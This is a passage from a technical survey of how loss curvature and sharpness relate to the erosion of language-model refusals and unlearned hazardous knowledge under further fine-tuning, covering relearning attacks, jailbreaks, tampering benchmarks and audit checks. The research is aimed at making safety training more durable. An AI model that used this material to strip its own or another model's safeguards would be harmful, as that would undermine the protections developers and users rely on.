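*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* (2026) follows the same order of events as safety training followed by benign fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-70M on narrow data, then trained it on pretraining text again while the new behaviour faded. They also varied the concentration, the share of fine-tuning data in the first stage. The rest was pretraining text, which is known to make fine-tuning last longer when mixed in.

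At each step of the reversal, they split the change in the fine-tuning loss into the gradient and curvature terms of the second-order expansion. The gradient term is positive when the step goes up an existing slope, which happens when the old and new training goals conflict. The curvature term can be positive even when the goals don't conflict.

The curvature term mattered more when the fine-tuning data were more concentrated, and sharpness along the direction of the reversal updates grew steadily with concentration. Curvature can therefore erase a behaviour even when gradients don't conflict, as *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues. This experiment doesn't test that paper's fourth-power law.

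Adding up the gradient and curvature terms step by step can understate the role of curvature. Suppose a model starts at the bottom of a valley in the loss and moves straight up one side in 100 equal steps. The slope at the start is zero, so the whole rise in loss comes from curvature. But because every step after the first begins on a slope, the gradient terms add up to 99% of the rise. With ten steps, they would add up to 90%. The sharpness along the reversal direction is more informative because it doesn't depend on how training is divided into steps.

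These measurements describe a model as it loses the behaviour. An auditor could make a similar measurement in advance, using the curvature of the safety loss along a gradient computed on ordinary text. It is not yet known whether this would predict how durable refusals are in a model a hundred times larger.

### Old-task curvature measured in advance

In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) computed the Hessian of the loss on an old task before training on a new one. Most of their networks were small image classifiers that learned one group of classes and then another. In one experiment, the network learned to classify images and then to judge the sentiment of short texts.

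Nearly 10% of the squared length of the first new-task update lay in the sharpest 0.06% of directions, compared with about 0.06% for a random update. The alignment persisted over the first 80 steps, even when the old task used images and the new one used text.

The researchers then compared the actual forgetting with the second-order estimate, ½ dᵀHd. The estimate captured the rise in the old loss, especially early on, while the gradient term predicted little forgetting or even an improvement. Random updates did negligible damage. By their calculation, the alignment made forgetting about a thousand times worse. Higher-order terms also contributed, so the estimate wasn't complete. (In 60-million-parameter language models, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* found that the same estimate was usually too high.)

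Peng and colleagues attribute the alignment to low-rank weights. Suppose a network has 100 hidden units, but after the old task its output depends on only one of them. Changing the weights that feed the other 99 units doesn't affect the output, so in that layer the old loss has curvature only along the weights that feed the one active unit. The new task's gradient is also confined to those weights, whatever the data, because it reaches the layer through the same output weights. Peng and colleagues prove a version of this for the first training step in deep linear networks, where the alignment needs at least two layers.

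This result casts doubt on the assumption of initial orthogonality in the Alignment Instability Condition. If safety training leaves a similar structure in the weights, benign fine-tuning would move them along the sharp directions from the first step, without its path having to bend. An auditor could then detect the danger with the simplest check, which is to measure the curvature of the safety loss along a fine-tuning gradient. But the networks in these experiments had learned nothing except the old tasks, whereas refusal is one of many behaviours in a chat model.

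### Relative critical sharpness

The largest test of an advance measurement used OLMo-2 7B. Critical sharpness, described earlier, shows how far a training update can go before the loss rises. Kalra and colleagues extend it to two losses. Let L₁ be the loss to protect and u an update computed from another loss, L₂. The relative critical learning rate η_c is the smallest η for which

L₁(θ − ηu) > L₁(θ),

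and the relative critical sharpness is 2/η_c. A high value means that even a small step towards the new goal harms the old one.

They computed updates from mixtures of maths data and DCLM, the web text used in pretraining, without changing the model. When the mixture was mostly maths, relative critical sharpness was about ten times higher for web text than for the other tasks. Adding web text lowered the sharpness for most tasks, but the sharpness rose for maths problems and for MMLU, the test of general knowledge, when the mixture was almost all web text. The curves crossed at about 70% web text, which suggested that this mixture would allow the highest learning rate without harming any one task.

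They then trained the model on 1 billion tokens with various mixtures and learning rates. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, were usually highest with little web text and a learning rate above the critical value for the pretraining loss. MMLU scores were best preserved below that value. The best compromise was a learning rate of 0.00003 with about 60% web text, close to the predicted 70%.

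The opposite outcomes make sense because maths was the new skill and MMLU tested old ones. They also show that a customer may have good reason to train past the critical learning rate. An alarm based on the pretraining loss would have flagged the runs that were best at maths.

The forecast is encouraging because it was computed from the model before training, but it is a single success with one model and one kind of new data. For the mixture OLMo-2's developers used, the method's recommended share of web text was 60%, compared with about 50% in their recipe. Kalra and colleagues have not tested whether 60% would have worked better.

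The measure also depends on more than curvature. For a quadratic loss, relative critical sharpness equals

uᵀH₁u / g₁ᵀu,

where g₁ and H₁ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss to protect. All the mixtures started from the same model, so H₁ and g₁ were the same each time, and only the direction of the update varied. Adding web text probably turned the update further down the slope of the web-text loss. This would increase the denominator and lower the ratio even if the curvature along the update stayed the same.

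This dependence on the slope is a problem for a safety loss at its minimum. There g₁ is zero, so any step along a direction of positive curvature raises the loss, and the relative critical sharpness is infinite. In the two-parameter safety loss described at the start, it would be infinite along both directions, although their curvatures are 99 and 1. An auditor could fix this by allowing a small rise in the loss. A rise of 0.1 lowers the probability of refusal from 95% to 86%. With that limit, the model could move 0.045 along the sharp direction and 0.45 along the flat one.

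The auditor would also have to use a safety loss as L₁. *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes safety as a smaller basin inside the region where a model keeps its basic abilities. A fine-tune could therefore leave the safety basin while the pretraining loss hardly changes.

### Catastrophic overtraining

A release alarm must rank models, and comparing checkpoints from one pretraining run is closer to that task. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion.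 After fine-tuning, it was worse by up to 3% on a test of instruction following and about 2% on several standard benchmarks. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining. It did not appear in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

The public checkpoints also differed in learning rate, so the team trained its own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. It added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured how much worse the models became at predicting web text. The damage grew steadily with the amount of pretraining, as did the damage from fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. When the increase in damage outweighed the improvement from further pretraining, the final model got worse.

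A linear network shows how this can happen. Suppose the network learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also takes larger weights, which amplify noise elsewhere in the network. With noise of variance γ² on each weight and layers of width d, this amplification adds 2dγ²σ to the loss. For a width of 100 and a variance of 0.0025, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds 1 through noise, so the perturbed network improves. Learning a feature of strength 0.3 lowers the loss by only 0.09 and adds 0.15, so the perturbed network gets worse.

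The noise test measures a weighted average of the curvature without computing a Hessian, and an auditor can run it before fine-tuning. In the experiments, noise damage and forgetting both rise with the number of pretraining tokens, but this doesn't show that the noise test would predict forgetting among models trained on the same number of tokens.

The decline also depends on the fine-tuning learning rate. A lower rate can delay or prevent it, though the model sometimes learns the new task less well. A longer-trained model that can learn the task at a much lower rate may perform no worse overall, despite its greater sensitivity.

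### The learning-rate explanation

Rofin and colleagues attribute overtraining to the falling learning rate near the end of pretraining, not to the number of tokens, because a lower rate raises the stability limit on sharpness.

They tested this on saved checkpoints from five language models by adding Gaussian noise to the weights and measuring how much the output distribution changed on pretraining text. They call the result estimated sharpness, but it too reflects average curvature, not the largest eigenvalue. They checked it against true sharpness only in a 14-million-parameter model.

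Two of the models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, were trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining. Their estimated sharpness stayed flat during that period and rose steeply when the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, the loss of general abilities after fine-tuning increased at the same point. The angle between the model's internal representations before and after fine-tuning had been steady until then, and it also increased.

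This is good evidence that training on more tokens doesn't by itself make a model fragile, since SmolLM3 was trained on many more without becoming sharper. It is weaker evidence that the learning rate is the cause, because developers sometimes change the data along with the learning rate, as OLMo-2's did in the final stage of training. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't claim causality.

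Another difficulty is that the small models in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* all finished with a learning rate of zero, yet those pretrained longer were more sensitive. The explanation could still hold, because a longer run on the same kind of schedule spends more steps at low learning rates. To separate the effect of those steps from the effect of longer pretraining, researchers would have to vary the total number of tokens while keeping the length of the decay phase fixed.

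Rofin and colleagues also varied the learning rate of fine-tuning in four models with 1 billion parameters. At the same training loss, models fine-tuned with higher rates had lost more of their general ability. Each model's runs started from the same checkpoint, so curvature at that checkpoint can't explain the difference.

Both overtraining studies measured sensitivity in a way that suits an audit, either before fine-tuning or on separate copies. The forgetting they found is less relevant, because it was a loss of general ability caused by training on conversations meant to make the models helpful and harmless. An auditor wants to know about the reverse case, in which training on ordinary data damages refusals.

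Random noise may work less well there, because Qwen2.5-7B's refusals survived random noise but did not survive fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. A noise test might still be useful for ranking checkpoints from one training run.

### Decline through flat directions

Continued training can also weaken the skill it is meant to improve. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 100 maths problems and saw its score rise and then fall. This happened with both a reinforcement-learning method and evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that score well.

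They explain the pattern with a quadratic model in which noise pushes the parameters away from the best point and training pulls them back. The pull is weaker along flat directions than along sharp ones, so the parameters drift farther, but each unit of distance reduces the reward less. With small steps, these effects cancel, and every direction eventually contributes about equally to the lost reward. In an example with 16 sharp directions and 112 flat ones, the flat ones eventually account for about seven-eighths of the loss. They take about 20 times as long as the sharp ones to reach their full contribution, which is why the score rises before it falls.

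Liang and colleagues did not measure the curvature of the Qwen models, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. The explanation also applies to the skill being trained. During benign fine-tuning, the data don't pull refusals back towards their best point, so the two effects no longer cancel.

### Drift along a direction set by training history

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* compares training recipes for models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. Some recipes produced models that scored the same immediately after post-training but differed greatly in how well they retained the post-trained skill after further fine-tuning. Mixing some of the post-training data into pretraining consistently improved the trade-off between keeping that skill and learning a new one.

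In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, Poppi and Lukas (2026) propose that the long early phase of training establishes the model's dominant behaviour. Safety training moves the model only a short way from that behaviour, so later fine-tuning tends to move it back. They define a reversion direction from the model's training history and compare it with the change in the model's internal representations during fine-tuning.

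After a single update, the cosine between the drift and the reversion direction was 0.429. By step 20 it was 0.647, so about 42% of the drift's squared length lay along the reversion direction. All 24 measurements exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions. This is a weak test because a network's activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so even an unrelated change could exceed that threshold. A harder test would compare the reversion direction with other directions in which the activations vary a lot.

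An intervention provides the stronger evidence. When Poppi and Lukas blocked movement along the reversion direction, harmfulness after fine-tuning fell from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of performance on the new task. The block also changed the cosine after 100 steps from 0.648 to −0.211. A perfect block would have left it near zero, so the model moved somewhat in the opposite direction. Part of the benefit may have come from pushing the model away from its earlier behaviour, not just from preventing its return.

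None of the curvature experiments above includes a comparable intervention on safety. But the two accounts are compatible, because history may determine where fine-tuning moves the model while curvature determines how much damage that movement does. The large cosine after one update suggests that the drift can begin without a bend in the path. The cosine's later growth could come from a bend, or from the noise of individual updates averaging out.

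The old behaviour could also be close by even if curvature at the released model is low. Suppose safety training raised the probability of refusal from 5% to 95%. Returning to the earlier state would raise the safety loss from 0.05 to 3.0, however flat the loss is at the released model. The distance back to that state would then matter more than the local curvature.

*AsFT* complicates this picture because it found that Llama-2-7B stayed safe over a long distance along the line between its unaligned and aligned versions. That line is in weight space, while Poppi and Lukas measured drift in activations, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But they mean an auditor can't assume that the path back to the base model is the most dangerous. Poppi and Lukas don't claim to have found a unique safety direction.

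Developers have the earlier checkpoints, so they could compute such a direction before release. Measuring the safety loss at several points along it would show the curvature and the distance at which refusals fail.

### Changes in output as a predictor

A simpler quantity may predict forgetting better than curvature does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared ways to predict how much old ability a model loses when it learns a new task. The best predictor was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' answers to prompts from the new task. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96. The Fisher-weighted change in the model's weights had an R² of 0.58.

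The two predictors are closely related, because the Fisher matrix gives the second-order estimate of this divergence. Measuring the divergence directly also captures the change in outputs that the estimate leaves out. The weaker score for the Fisher-weighted change is therefore evidence against a local approximation, but not against the idea that sensitivity matters.

The 96% figure may not carry over to other settings. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) points out that most of the evidence came from synthetic tasks. In its own experiments across several models, training methods and data sets, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Some models changed their outputs more than others but forgot less.

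Neither comparison was specifically about refusals. Calculating the divergence also requires a fine-tuned model, so an auditor who wanted to use it before release would have to fine-tune a copy first.

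## Experiments that train models to be flatter

Some experiments lower a model's curvature during training and check whether it then keeps more of what it learned. This is a stronger test than measuring curvature and forgetting side by side, which can't settle whether one causes the other. Researchers have run these experiments on general knowledge and on the removal of dangerous knowledge, but less thoroughly on refusals.

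### Sharpness-aware minimisation step by step

SAM replaces each ordinary training step with three stages:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current parameters θ and move a short distance ρ straight uphill, to θ + ρg/‖g‖. To first order, this is the worst point within that distance.
2. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
3. Go back to θ and apply the second gradient there.

The two-weight network from earlier has output w₁w₂ and a target of 1. If it starts at (2, 0.6), with ρ and the learning rate both 0.1, the uphill move leads to (2.03, 0.70), where the gradient is (0.29, 0.83). Subtracting a tenth of that gradient from the starting point gives (1.97, 0.52), while an ordinary step would give (1.99, 0.56).

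Ordinary training in small steps stops near (1.97, 0.51), where the sharpness is 4.2. Over many steps, SAM keeps drifting towards (1, 1), where the output is the same and the sharpness is 2. SAM's second gradient slightly shrinks both weights in proportion to their size, and training then restores the output mainly by raising the smaller one.

SAM doesn't act only on the largest eigenvalue. The loss at the uphill point is roughly L + ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ²κ, where g is the gradient and κ is the curvature along it. With ρ = 0.05, a slope of 1 adds 0.05 to this loss and a curvature of 10 adds only 0.0125, so SAM may mainly penalise steep slopes. Researchers think SAM lowers the sum of all the eigenvalues when each batch has one example, and the largest eigenvalue when each batch is the full data set. ASAM, the adaptive version, lets large weights move farther than small ones in the uphill stage. Both methods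 compute two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

### Flatter pretraining

The largest test is *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, with over 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. The team trained models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens, using either SAM or AdamW, a standard form of Adam. It then fine-tuned them on code, maths, instructions or music at a wide range of learning rates. It compared models that had learned the new data equally well, because a model that learns less usually forgets less.

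When 60-million-parameter models pretrained on 192 billion tokens were fine-tuned on code, their pretraining loss rose by about 0.5 if they had been pretrained with AdamW and 0.1 if they had been pretrained with SAM. SAM's advantage was smallest on the instruction data, probably because that data resembles the pretraining text. SAM models often started with a slightly worse pretraining loss, so they might have forgotten less because they were less fully trained. But they still forgot less than AdamW models when checkpoints had the same starting loss.

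Changes to the learning rate had a similar effect. Higher peak rates reduced forgetting, as did a shorter final phase in which the rate decays. Forgetting was lowest with the shortest decay phase tested, 5% of training, while pretraining loss was lowest with 20%. Because the number of tokens stayed fixed, this comparison supports the view of Rofin and colleagues that low learning rates late in training make models fragile.

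SAM also works when used only near the end of pretraining. The team took a copy of OLMo-2-1B already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, using either SAM or the standard recipe. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version scored slightly lower on a set of benchmarks (42.9 against 43.2). After fine-tuning, it had lost 31% less than the standard version on one maths data set, 22% less on another and 35% less on instructions. The paper's conclusion reports no improvement on music, although its results section describes gains on all four data sets. Rounding the weights to 4 bits did 40% less damage to the SAM version. Rounding errors don't follow a gradient, so SAM seems to have lowered sensitivity in many directions, not just those that fine-tuning uses.

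The team then tested whether lower curvature could explain the reduced forgetting, using the 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on code. The curvature of the pretraining loss along the fine-tuning update was lower for SAM models at every token budget, and it fell steadily as the peak learning rate rose. The second-order estimate of forgetting exceeded the actual amount by more for AdamW models and for models pretrained on more tokens, where SAM helped most. Curvature therefore explains the direction of SAM's advantage better than its size.

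*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* concludes that forgetting fell because the models were flatter, not because the updates were shorter. Lower curvature along the update shows that flattening contributed, but forgetting also depends on the update's squared length, which could also have changed. This curvature can't be measured before fine-tuning, because the update doesn't exist yet. The workshop version of the paper called sharpness a "meaningful and predictive property" of pretrained models. The later version more cautiously treats sharpness as a proxy and leaves open which measurement would best predict robustness.

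### Unlearning and relearning

Unlearning removes particular knowledge from a trained model, such as facts that could help make a biological weapon. In a relearning attack, someone fine-tunes the model on a few of the removed examples to bring the knowledge back. Relearning attacks and benign fine-tuning both test how well a restriction survives further training, but relearning attacks are the harsher test.

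In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) added SAM to negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that treats the examples to be removed as rejected answers. They applied SAM only to the forgetting loss, not to the loss that preserves other abilities. They also tried averaging the loss over random changes to the weights, and directly penalising curvature along the gradient. The table gives Zephyr-7B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25% and a lower score means better unlearning.

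| Relearning data | NPO | NPO with SAM | NPO with random changes | NPO with curvature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 26% | 25% |
| 20 examples, one pass | 43% | 30% | 35% | 38% |
| 40 examples, one pass | 61% | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63% | 55% | 59% | 57% |
| 20 examples, two passes | 60% | 37% | 54% | 41% |
| 20 examples, three passes | 63% | 41% | 58% | 48% |

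SAM slowed relearning in every case but lowered the MMLU score by two points. It also helped against fine-tuning on 60 news items, maths problems or movie-review sentences, which is closer to what an ordinary customer might do.

It is less clear that flatness produced the benefit. The method that penalised curvature directly did worse than SAM in all five relearning tests, though it might have done better with a different penalty strength. SAM also protected the model against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a restriction. Jailbreaks don't change the weights, so a flat loss in weight space doesn't obviously help against them. Fan and colleagues found that SAM changed the first few tokens of the model's answers more than plain NPO did. Perhaps SAM removed the knowledge more thoroughly, so fine-tuning took longer to restore it.

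Their mathematical argument also has a gap. They approximate SAM's loss as L + ρ‖g‖, where g is the gradient of L, and infer that training drives Hv to zero, where H is the Hessian of L and v is the direction of g. But at a stationary point of this approximate loss, Hv equals −g/ρ if g is nonzero, and v is undefined if g is zero.

Later work has done more to extend the method than to explain it. *SAUL* (2026) applies sharpness-aware training to both losses, so the model keeps its other abilities under small weight changes while the removed knowledge stays hard to recover. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) uses SAM to remove hallucinations from models that handle both images and text. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) calls existing defences, including SAM, "largely empirical" and says the reason for the weakness is "poorly understood".

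Flatness may not be the right aim for the data a model should forget. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, got their best results in image classifiers by splitting the model in two. They trained one part with SAM on the images to keep, and trained the other to be as sharp as possible on the images to forget. This makes it harder to argue that flatter is better as a general rule, but it doesn't show that sharp unlearning resists relearning, because their main aim was complete forgetting.

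### Flatter safety training

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) applied SAM during safety training in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, using a method called ShaPO. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. They then picked the 1% of feed-forward neurons whose outputs best matched the probe. During preference training, SAM's uphill move changed only these neurons, and only on every fifth step.

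On LLaMA-3-8B, average attack success on four outside test sets fell from 22.9% with direct preference optimisation (DPO) to 1.4% with ShaPO. Most of that gain didn't come from flatness, because Dr.DPO, a noise-resistant version of DPO without SAM, already reached 2.1%. A separate comparison added only the SAM step to ordinary DPO:

| Parameters moved uphill | Attack success, first judge | Attack success, second judge |
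|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 16.9% |
| Random selection | 28.6% | 16.9% |
| All | 26.8% | 15.1% |
| Safety neurons only | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The effect is real but small. On requests like those in the training data, it disappeared in one judge's scores and was half a point in the other's.

Yang and colleagues also report the largest Hessian eigenvalue, which fell from 25.2 in the base model to 15.0 with DPO, 9.5 with Dr.DPO and 6.2 with ShaPO. The models got safer in the same order. But most of the drop came before any sharpness-aware training, and greater confidence in the safer answer could explain much of the drop. The main curvature term of the DPO loss contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to preferring the safer answer. If Yang and colleagues measured this loss with the base model as the reference, p starts at 50%, and raising it to about 93% would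 by itself cut the curvature fourfold.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* uses SAM to improve DPO, which can accidentally lower the probability of preferred answers because errors grow quickly along sharp directions. If SAM leaves a model more likely to refuse, its refusals could last longer even if the loss is no flatter.

ShaPO's tests cover familiar requests, new kinds of harmful request and mislabelled training data. None of them involves fine-tuning the finished model, so they measure other kinds of robustness, not whether the safety training survives further fine-tuning.

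### Fisher-weighted penalties

Instead of flattening the model in advance, a developer can make fine-tuning avoid the directions that matter for safety. Elastic weight consolidation does this by adding a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

(c/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢdᵢ²

Here dᵢ is the change in weight i, Fᵢ is that weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher matrix, and c sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is the second-order estimate of damage, but it ignores interactions between weights. It would therefore treat the sharp and flat directions in the earlier two-parameter safety loss alike.

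In the pretraining experiments, the elastic weight consolidation penalty balanced learning and forgetting better when the starting model was trained with SAM than when it was trained with AdamW.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues used a related penalty in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*. They fine-tuned three guard models, which screen requests before they reach another AI system, on 2,000 Alpaca examples. The penalty limited changes in the models' internal activations on a small set of harmful and harmless prompts, with more weight on directions that the paper describes as important according to Fisher information.

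| Guard model | Refusals before | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% |

Each figure is based on only 20 harmful prompts, so one prompt changes it by five percentage points. Hossain and colleagues counted refusals by searching for keywords. This is a poor test of models built to label requests, as the original LlamaGuard's figure of 5% suggests. In a larger test judged by another model, WildGuard's attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning, but fell to 3.6% with the penalty.

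These results provide little evidence about curvature, because the "Fisher" weights are averages of squared activations and involve no gradients. The tables also omit a version with equal weights, which would show whether the weighting helped. Since the penalty acts during fine-tuning, it protects a model only if the customer fine-tuning it agrees to use the penalty.

### Protection that weakens with more data

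The mitigation runs by Guo and colleagues are the most direct test of refusals after benign fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, using ordinary full fine-tuning, full fine-tuning with ASAM, or LoRA. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Starting model | Full, 100 | Full, 5,000 | ASAM, 100 | ASAM, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
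| Llama, standard | 75.4% | 71.2% | 63.3% | 68.5% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 85.7% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 67.3% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 59.6% | 67.6% | 42.1% | 49.4% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, standard | 63.6% | 57.9% | 32.7% | 60.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 72.4% | 69.4% | 18.7% | 52.1% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 67.5% | 57.6% | 24.5% | 34.2% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

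On average, ASAM lowered attack success by 28 points after 100 examples and by 11 after 5,000. For LoRA, the reductions were 63 and 36 points. In the two Llama models with extra safety training, however, ASAM's advantage hardly changed between 100 and 5,000 examples.

These experiments applied ASAM to the customer's fine-tuning, not to the safety training. All the methods in a given table row started from the same released model, so the runs test whether gentler fine-tuning does less damage, not whether a flatter released model is more durable.

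Guo and colleagues attribute the protection to lower sharpness near the model's output, but the models trained with ASAM may also have learned less from the new data. Comparing runs at the same fine-tuning loss, as in the pretraining experiments, would help separate these explanations. ASAM also used batches half the size of those in ordinary full fine-tuning, so it took twice as many steps. LoRA's learning rate was four times as high. Guo and colleagues write that they applied ASAM's perturbation radius "at the beginning". If ASAM was active only early in each run, that could explain its weaker effect on 5,000 examples.

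Flattening might only delay the damage. If a model moves steadily in one direction and its safety loss is quadratic, the distance it travels before the loss rises by a given amount is proportional to one over the square root of the curvature. Cutting the curvature fourfold, as ShaPO appeared to do, doubles that distance, but fine-tuning on 5,000 examples instead of 100 takes 50 times as many steps. Low curvature at the start could therefore matter a lot early in fine-tuning and very little by the end, especially if the curvature rises along the way.

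But the fading advantage doesn't prove this. Ordinary full fine-tuning had already done most of its damage after 100 examples, and attack success fell slightly in five of the six models when the data grew to 5,000 examples. Any method that only slows the damage will look less useful once the damage levels off, whether or not it works through curvature.

The unlearning results suggest that the variety of the data matters too. Three passes over 20 examples and one pass over 60 show the model the same number of examples. The model reached 63% accuracy in both cases with plain NPO, but with SAM it reached 41% after the repeated examples and 55% after the varied ones. New examples may push the model in directions that SAM left sharp, or they may just contain more of the missing knowledge.

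A cleaner experiment would train several versions of one model to refuse with the same probability but with different safety curvature. Researchers would measure each version's curvature spectrum, then fine-tune all the versions on the same harmless data until they had learned the new task equally well. If the flatter versions kept more of their refusals after both 100 and 5,000 examples, curvature at release would deserve more weight as a warning.

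## Curvature checks compared with trial fine-tuning and other checks

Nobody has yet run such an experiment, so a sharpness reading at release has no known error rate. An auditor can instead fine-tune a copy of the model on harmless data and count how often it still refuses harmful requests. This trial fine-tuning measures durability directly, and a short trial takes far less compute than estimating a curvature spectrum.

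### The cost of a trial

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that behavioural tests of an unmodified model cannot certify its behaviour after an update. Trial fine-tuning does change the weights, and Guo and colleagues found that 100 harmless examples can be enough to break refusal.

The simplest unit for comparing compute is the example gradient, the compute needed to calculate the gradient on one example. Trial fine-tuning with five passes over 100 examples, in batches of 20, takes 25 steps and 500 example gradients. Answering 300 harmful requests adds about 100, because a forward pass takes about a third as much compute as a gradient. Grading the answers with a judge model of the same size adds another 100. The total is about 700, assuming all texts have similar lengths.

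The Lanczos run can use the settings from *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), which uses 100 steps to find the largest Hessian eigenvalue and reports that about 500 examples are enough for a stable estimate. Each step takes two gradient passes over the data, so the run takes 200 passes, or 100,000 example gradients. This is about 140 times as much computation as the trial.

*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* reports a speed for a 32-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. At that speed, the training part of the trial would take about 70 seconds and the Lanczos run nearly four hours. Small batches and word-by-word generation would slow the trial down somewhat. Full fine-tuning with Adam typically needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 512 GB for this model. Storing 100 Lanczos vectors would take more than ten times as much.

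One trial isn't enough, because runs that differ only in their random seed can end more than 20 points apart. An auditor might run both full fine-tuning and LoRA on five data sets, with three seeds for each combination. Those 30 short trials would take 21,000 example gradients, about a fifth as many as the Lanczos run.

A short trial can also miss damage that appears only after more fine-tuning. In the LoRA runs of Guo and colleagues, the standard Llama-3.1-8B still refused nearly every harmful request after fine-tuning on 100 examples, but no longer did so after 5,000. Five passes over 5,000 examples take 25,000 example gradients, so 30 trials of that length would take 750,000, which is more compute than seven Lanczos runs need. Which check takes less compute therefore depends on how much fine-tuning the auditor wants to cover.

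Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran much larger trials in *TamperBench*, testing 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, including benign fine-tuning. They searched 40 configurations for each combination of model and tampering type, 7,560 in total. For each combination, they kept the most harmful result among the configurations that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. That limit matters because Qwen3-8B's score dropped from 59% to 18% when the search ignored general ability.

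On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Benign fine-tuning did less damage and showed the differences between models more clearly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after benign fine-tuning, and a version with extra protection averaged 0.26. After malicious tampering, both averaged 0.85. An auditor therefore has to decide whether to protect against careless customers or deliberate attackers. The worst of 40 configurations is a reasonable measure of the damage an attacker could do, but it overstates what an ordinary customer is likely to cause.

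### What curvature could add

Trial fine-tuning covers only the data sets that the auditor tries. Curvature checks could cover more, since the auditor can compute a gradient on each new data set and measure the curvature of the safety loss along it. With 100 examples for the gradient and two forward passes over 300 answers, each check takes about as much compute as 300 example gradients. Screening 1,000 data sets would take the equivalent of 300,000 example gradients, compared with 700,000 for short trials. The saving is modest, and a gradient computed at the released model can miss later changes in the direction of fine-tuning.

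A developer could also measure curvature during safety training. Rofin and colleagues' noise-based estimate needs no second derivatives, and it closely tracked the true sharpness in a small model. A developer could compute such an estimate at every checkpoint and run trial fine-tuning whenever it jumps, although rising confidence in refusals can lower the estimate. Granziol and Juarev recommend a similarly limited role for such measures, as "diagnostic aids rather than definitive measures".

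Third, curvature checks might help locate the weakness. A trial gives only an attack success rate, which doesn't show which layers to protect, whereas Guo and colleagues used layer-by-layer Fisher measurements to choose their protective methods. However, their clearest signal appeared only after fine-tuning, when an auditor could instead swap layers between the original and fine-tuned models.

### The width of the safety basin

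Randomly perturbing a model's weights is a simpler test than computing a curvature spectrum. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this to four open chat models in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. Each model kept refusing harmful requests within a region around its original weights, and abruptly lost its safety outside it. They called this region a safety basin.

VISAGE is the average percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses as its weights are moved along a random direction. The auditor scales the direction to the size of the weights in each layer, then moves the model forward and backward along it by up to half that size. The scaling makes VISAGE scores more comparable between models than raw sharpness is.

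The test needs the weights but no gradients or fine-tuning data. With three directions, 20 points on each and 80 requests per point, the model generates 4,800 answers. This takes about as much compute as 1,600 example gradients, more than twice the compute of a short trial.

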